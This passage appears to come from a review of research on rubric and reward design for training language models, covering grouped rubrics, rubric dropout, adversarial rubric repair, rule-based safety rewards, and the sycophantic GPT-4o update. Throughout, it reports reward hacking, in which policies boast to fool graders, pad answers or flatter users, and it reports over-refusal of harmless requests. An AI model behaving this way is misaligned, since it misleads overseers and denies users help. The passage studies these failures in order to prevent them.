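In the grouped version, a set of criteria earns its combined weight only if all of them hold. Suppose group *k* has weight *W_k* and each criterion *i* holds independently with probability *pᵢ*. The benefit of improving on one criterion is then:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_{\ell} W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

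Suppose a group of four equal criteria carries 40% of the total weight. Under a plain sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion by 10 percentage points always adds 0.01 to the expected reward. Under grouping, the same improvement adds 0.005 if the policy meets each of the other three half the time, and 0.034 if it meets each of them 95% of the time. Grouping therefore gives the policy less reward than a plain sum for meeting an isolated easy criterion, and more for completing a group it has nearly finished.

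The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites the criteria. A language model sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation and turns each group into a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause naming something that voids the whole group. The grader gives the answer one yes-or-no verdict per paragraph.

For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method turned 32 criteria into four paragraphs, on recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent fails the emergency paragraph. But because the method adds up the four weighted verdicts, the answer could still earn 174 of the 233 points (75%) from the other three.

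### Results with the criteria held fixed

The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times with each reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
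| Original criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and also raised coverage. Shorter answers and heavier weights for critical criteria recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness. This is strong evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss.

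The trial is weaker evidence that grouping criteria is the remedy, because a single overall score, given with the rubric in view, worked just as well. With the larger model, that score reached 47.6 for appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum. Merging all of ProRubric's paragraphs into one left appropriateness unchanged at 36.9. The researchers do not claim that requiring all criteria to hold is the best rule, since partial credit for each paragraph worked about as well. None of the successful rewards was a sum of separate scores for each criterion.

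Adding information to the rubrics helped about as much as grouping. The researchers added one fixed criterion to every rubric: the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum. Appropriateness reached 43.1 when the criterion was used with ProRubric and 44.1 when it was used with one overall score. The researchers left the criterion out of their method because it is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria. The result still suggests that the original rubrics were incomplete as well as poorly aggregated.

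A KL penalty made ProRubric more useful. At a penalty strength of 0.01, the policy scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, so it kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness. The weighted sum with the same penalty scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, but ordinary fine-tuning on example answers raised it above that level, to 66.3, and matched ProRubric's HealthBench score. The examples were the best of six answers according to a rubric, so a rubric can be useful for choosing training examples even when optimising its score directly does harm. The fine-tuned models did worse on some other tests, and the larger one dropped 12 points on GPQA Diamond.

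### Judges without the rubric

The researchers also asked two reference judges to compare whole answers without any rubric. These are the shares of decided medical comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Trained policy | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| ProRubric | 33.1% | 80.2% |

Both results favour ProRubric over the weighted sum, but the judges' scores differ on whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. Using the physicians' criteria, GPT-5.6-luna also scored the simple grouping slightly above ProRubric, by 22.4 to 20.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's paragraphs, which could have biased its scores, though using another model to write them changed appropriateness by less than 2 points. No clinicians rated the trained policies' answers. On an existing set of physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with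 physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another.

The damage also depended on the subject. The weighted sum lowered appropriateness, as measured by four general criteria, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. ProRubric did better than the weighted sum in all four subjects. In science, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria seems to have mattered there. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions that rewards broad coverage.

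### Hiding criteria at random

A rubric that never changes gives the policy a stable target. If a tidy template satisfies "well organised" on every prompt, training reinforces the template at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the target less stable by leaving a random subset of criteria out of the reward at each step:

$$r_S(x,y) = \frac{1}{W_S} \sum_{j \in S} w_j \, c_j(x,y), \qquad W_S = \sum_{j \in S} w_j$$

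Here *S* is the set of criteria that count at that step, *cⱼ* is the grader's mark on criterion *j*, and *wⱼ* is its weight. The same criteria apply to every response to a prompt, so the scores remain comparable. The grader still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

Suppose a user asks which painkiller to take late in pregnancy. The rubric for this prompt has six items, and three of them count each time the prompt comes up. Response A is neatly formatted but omits a warning, while response B includes the warning and is written in plain paragraphs.

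| Criterion | Weight | A | B | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable painkiller | 4 | Met | Met | Counts | Counts |
| Warns against ibuprofen | 3 | Not met | Met | Counts | Hidden |
| Gives the maximum daily dose | 3 | Not met | Not met | Hidden | Hidden |
| Uses headings | 2 | Met | Not met | Hidden | Counts |
| Ends with a summary | 2 | Met | Not met | Hidden | Counts |
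| Uses plain language | 2 | Met | Met | Counts | Hidden |

On the full rubric, A scores 10/16 and B scores 9/16, so training would favour A every time. With the first selection, A scores 6/9 and B scores 9/9. With the second, A scores 8/8 and B scores 4/8. Of the 20 possible selections of three criteria, A scores higher in 10, B scores higher in 9, and they tie in one.

A still earns more points on average across all the selections, so dropout does not correct the rubric's priorities. It makes a narrow lead unreliable, while a response that is better on most criteria still wins nearly every time. The researchers offer this as an intuition and say they have not established the mechanism.

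They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the policies on prompts and criteria from outside the training data, using HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and subject | Full rubric, peak | Full rubric, late | Half hidden, late |
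|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually reduced the late decline but had little effect on the peak. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't use a reference judge to find the peak. In the one setting where the researchers tried hiding 60% of the criteria, the late score was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

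The gains in medicine may be partly chance. Most results come from one run, and when the researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria hidden, it scored 23.1 late in training instead of 26.2, which removes the whole improvement. The largest model's gain in science is bigger, but late in ordinary training all of its science responses reached the length limit. A length penalty might have prevented some of the decline, but the researchers did not test one.

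They also tried hiding similarly worded criteria together. If two criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, independent dropout hides both only 25% of the time, while hiding them as a block hides both 50% of the time. Block dropout raised late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two medical runs, and block dropout scores about a point lower when the earlier runs of each method are compared.

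Dropout adds no information and keeps the weighted sum. *Rubric Dropout* used a reference judge with new criteria, which is a good test of whether the policy had learned more than the training grader's scoring patterns. But that judge still scored answers against a checklist, and the paper reports no comparison of whole answers by a judge without one. The results therefore cannot show whether dropout prevents the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric.

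### Attacking the rubric before training

Hiding a rubric's criteria doesn't add any that it lacks. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a deliberately flawed answer that earns full marks. If another model confirms that the flaw seriously lowers the answer's quality, a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

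In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches that error. A narrow repair, such as a criterion about location, would still miss other errors, such as a false population figure.

In the first test, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two existing responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws and 72.8% when it wrote full-mark answers without looking for flaws. Most of the gain therefore depended on having a concrete answer with a confirmed flaw. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the rubrics did not improve simply by getting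 longer.

The team then trained three Qwen models on 2,000 user prompts, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Training with the repaired rubrics raised the 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9% to 33.6%. The model reached 30.2% with the original rubrics and 31.9% with those from *Chasing the Tail*. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the repaired rubrics beat the original ones by only 0.7 points.

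AlpacaEval compares whole responses, so this success does not depend on the training rubrics. However, GPT-4.1 judged the responses and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, so the two models may share preferences. *Rubric Armor* describes its evidence about reward hacking as indirect. It compares final policies and does not show whether quality kept rising with the reward during training. The repairs require several model calls for every prompt, and a mistaken judgement about a flaw can introduce a bad criterion.

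### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) uses responses that the policy actually writes, whereas an attacker working before training has to guess what the policy will do. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to a prompt, with one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It looks for important differences that the rubric misses and turns them into weighted criteria, usually about eight per prompt after it removes duplicates.

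For example, a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide might give full marks to any answer that mentions limewater turning milky. One answer might also make the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. The original rubric scores them equally, but a new criterion can distinguish them.

The paper proves that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. This supports adding criteria that belong to the true reward, but it does not guarantee that o3-mini will choose those criteria or weight them correctly.

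The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using rubrics written by people, then tried several ways of extending them. The figures are win rates:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| One overall rating without a rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Rubrics plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
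| Rubrics plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Rubrics plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The last row compares the current policy with the one from the previous step. Criteria drawn from pairs of responses raised the AlpacaEval score by 8.6 points over human-written rubrics, but by only 2.4 points after correcting for length. Fixed general criteria, which Rezaei and colleagues took from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, did almost as well on the length-corrected score. The advantage was clearer on Arena-Hard, where finding differences between two responses also worked better than examining one response at a time.

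These benchmarks score whole responses, so they test more than compliance with the rubric. They do not show whether the new criteria delayed reward hacking, because the researchers did not track these scores during training. The comparison with an overall rating is also uneven, because o3-mini gave that rating while GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics. A developer using this method must run eight extra comparisons per prompt at every step, and the training reward becomes harder to interpret because its criteria keep changing.

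### Penalties for known tricks

The simplest change to a rubric is to add a criterion that forbids a trick the developer has already seen. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early policies learned to write claims such as "all instructions are followed", much like those in *OPD Before RL*. The team added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the response contain no odd additions, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and that its last sentence be complete.

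These criteria are powerful because of the aggregation rule, which gives the policy a reward of 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single boast can therefore reduce the reward to 0. In a weighted sum of ten equal criteria, the same boast would lower the reward by a tenth, and it could make up for that loss by misleading the grader on the other nine.

He and colleagues say that the two criteria solved the problem and that the tricks returned when the criteria were removed. They give examples but do not report how often the tricks occurred. They had also fine-tuned the grader on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728 and, they say, made it harder to fool. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much the criteria achieved by themselves. Neither criterion would catch a trick the team had not yet noticed.

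After the full training procedure, the model met every criterion on 58.1% of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 51.4%. People wrote the rubrics and o3-mini judged the answers, so neither the criteria nor the judge was used in training. The IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0.

The team also tried rewarding the fraction of criteria met. The policy trained this way averaged 53.6% on AdvancedIF. It did better than the all-or-nothing policy on instructions carried over from earlier turns (64.4% against 56.4%) but worse on the other two categories. For an equal mix of the two rewards, the published average is 55.7%, but the three category scores average 52.8%. AdvancedIF gives credit only when a response meets every criterion, which favours a policy trained on the same rule. That advantage may not hold on tasks where a partly correct answer is still useful.

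## What developers report from deployed models

Companies that train widely used models publish less about their rewards than academic researchers do. Their reports can show that a company used several graders and what it believes went wrong, but seldom what would have happened with a single score. The reports also often omit details of the data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a transparency scorecard for GPT-4, quotes OpenAI's statement that its report gives no further details on dataset construction.

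### GPT-4's rule-based graders

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly with RLHF on human rankings. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early version refused some harmless requests and misbehaved on others where the labellers' instructions had been too vague. OpenAI therefore added a second reward on some of the training prompts, with GPT-4 itself grading the policy's response using a human-written rubric.

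The rubric was a multiple-choice question. In the published example, the grader picks the option that matches the response, based on whether the response refuses, gives reasons and contains harmful content. OpenAI rewarded the policy for refusing requests for harmful content and for answering prompts known to be safe. It also had its models rewrite disallowed requests into very similar harmless ones, and used the graders to check that the policy did not refuse the harmless versions.

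OpenAI weighted this reward to override the preference model's undesired preferences, and rewrote some of the preference data that conflicted with the rules. In their later experiment, Mu and colleagues kept this basic design but replaced the single choice with separate yes-or-no propositions.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. Neither figure measures over-refusal. OpenAI attributes these improvements to all its safety measures together, and the two models also differed in other ways, so the figures do not show how much the rules contributed.

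In 2024, OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards in its safety training since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in future models. It also warned that replacing human safety checks with AI ones could reduce human oversight and amplify a grader's biases. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, says GPT-4.5 inherits many earlier measures for training refusals. These may include rule-based rewards, but the card does not confirm this.

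### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta split its reward into only two parts. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, one reward model may struggle to judge both helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict. Meta therefore collected separate comparisons for each, with separate guidelines for annotators, and trained two models. The table gives their accuracy at predicting which response annotators preferred:

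| Reward model | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Meta takes this as a sign that separate models make the task easier. But Meta had also trained the helpfulness model on safety comparisons, and its accuracy on safety was only 1.7 percentage points below the safety model's. The gap was larger, 94.3% against 89.9%, when annotators considered one response significantly better. The published comparison does not include a combined model designed to judge both helpfulness and safety, so it is weak evidence that using separate models improved accuracy.

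During reinforcement learning, Meta used a rule to choose which score counted. If *Rₛ* is the safety score and *Rₕ* the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score was:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety risk, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then rescaled the result and subtracted a KL penalty. Helpfulness did not affect this score on tagged prompts, so a dangerous answer could not score higher by being useful.

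On other prompts, the rule creates a sudden jump in the reward. Suppose two responses both score 0.90 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.14 for safety and the other 0.16. The first gets a reward of 0.14 and the second gets 0.90. The rule can also put responses in the wrong order. A perfectly safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would get 0.05, less than the first response's 0.14.

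The threshold also missed 45% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. Missed responses to untagged prompts would be scored on helpfulness alone.

False alarms could also be a problem on ordinary prompts. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe responses. If only 1% of responses to ordinary prompts were unsafe, the same error rate would make about nine in ten flags wrong. The true share of wrong flags is probably lower, because safe answers to ordinary questions are easier to recognise.

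To check for reward hacking, Meta also scored responses with a more general reward model trained on a variety of public preference data, and found that these scores did not diverge from those of its own reward models. Meta suggests that regularly collecting new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward models may have helped. It did not train a policy on a single score for comparison, so its results don't show whether using separate scores helped prevent reward hacking.

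### Safe-completions and multiplied scores

OpenAI also moved to two scores for GPT-5, but multiplied them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as a response to a weakness in refusal training. The earlier model o3 had learned to answer or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. It gave detailed instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic device when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same information in more suspicious wording.

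The new reward for response *i* is:

$$r_i = h_i \times s_i$$

The safety score *s* is 1 for a response that fully complies with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. Invented scores for four responses to a risky request show how multiplying differs from averaging:

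| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Overview with a borderline detail | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives little reward to either dangerous instructions or a bare refusal, so it discourages over-refusal as well as harm. However, the last response scores higher than the fully compliant overview because its extra helpfulness makes up for a small violation. Yuan and colleagues say they aim to maximise helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but the product strictly enforces the policy only when the safety grader gives a zero.

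To test the approach, OpenAI trained two models similar to its o4-mini model, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. For each pair, three to five people judged responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names:

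| Comparison | Model | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

These are good results for safe-completions, and people's judgements do not depend on the training graders. The controlled comparison is more informative than the one between o3 and GPT-5, because those models also differ in design, data and general ability.

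Safety results were more mixed when OpenAI's automatic grader scored responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, except for a small decline on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. Yuan and colleagues say the additional failures were probably less severe.

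The helpfulness of safe responses to malicious requests rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a response that offers safety education 2. OpenAI's public announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, says the method improves both safety and helpfulness, especially for dual-use requests. The controlled results support the helpfulness claim broadly, but the automatic grader measured a safety gain mainly on the dual-use requests.

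The experiment tested a whole training method, not just the reward. OpenAI also changed the fine-tuning examples to show the model how to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with alternatives. Around the same time, it changed the test in its policy on illegal acts from whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether a response would meaningfully help someone cause harm. The paper does not specify which policy the refusal-trained model in the controlled pair learned. It also does not compare multiplication with another way of combining the scores.

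Outside evidence is limited. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), from developers of a rival model, gives GPT-5 a score of 11.3 and GPT-4o a score of 17.7 on a test where higher scores mostly mean fewer refusals. The test's 166 prompts come from categories that leading models typically refuse, so it does not measure over-refusal of harmless requests. Its judge was set up to detect refusals, and may have counted a response as a refusal even if it declined the request but offered safe alternatives.

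Anthropic appears to have combined helpfulness and policy compliance less explicitly. Citing the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Yuan and colleagues report that the model's training favored responses that were both more helpful and within policy. They say this balances the two qualities without computing a combined score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because changes to the rewards used in training had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful ideas. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account three days later.

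OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or publish the signals' weights.

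For example, suppose the existing reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new reward based on user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.8. In a weighted average, the flattering answer scores higher once the new reward has more than about 29% of the weight, even though neither reward's scores have changed.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of those required for release specifically tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small share of users who were given the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so a flattering model could do well on both the tests and the reward.

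The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

Because OpenAI withdrew the whole update, the rollback does not show how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report retraining the model without that reward. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who gave his opinion that training on thumbs-up data at all is risky.

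The episode illustrates the risk that adding a seemingly useful reward signal will weaken the protection another signal provides. It does not test narrow rules, because a thumbs-up expresses a user's overall reaction and so resembles a preference judgement more than an answer to a specific question about the response. A reward for avoiding unjustified praise might have reduced the problem, but OpenAI did not report testing one.

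### A personality reward that spread

OpenAI later had a problem with a narrower reward, designed for "Nerdy", a playful personality that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how this reward led models to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, when ChatGPT was mentioning goblins 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out. After mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore almost 80 times as common with that personality as without it.

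OpenAI then compared responses that contained the two words with responses to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to favour the responses with the words. The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as the model used the words more with those instructions during training, its use of them without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own responses as fine-tuning examples helped the habit spread.

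This is better evidence about a particular reward than the account of the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI identified a signal that favoured the words and tracked them during training. It counts against the claim that developers can adjust one behaviour through its own reward without changing others. But the study did not include a training run without the reward, and no outside group has the data to check it. The reward also scored a general style, which is broader than a proposition such as "contains a short apology".

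OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the two words and similar ones from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to discourage these mentions.
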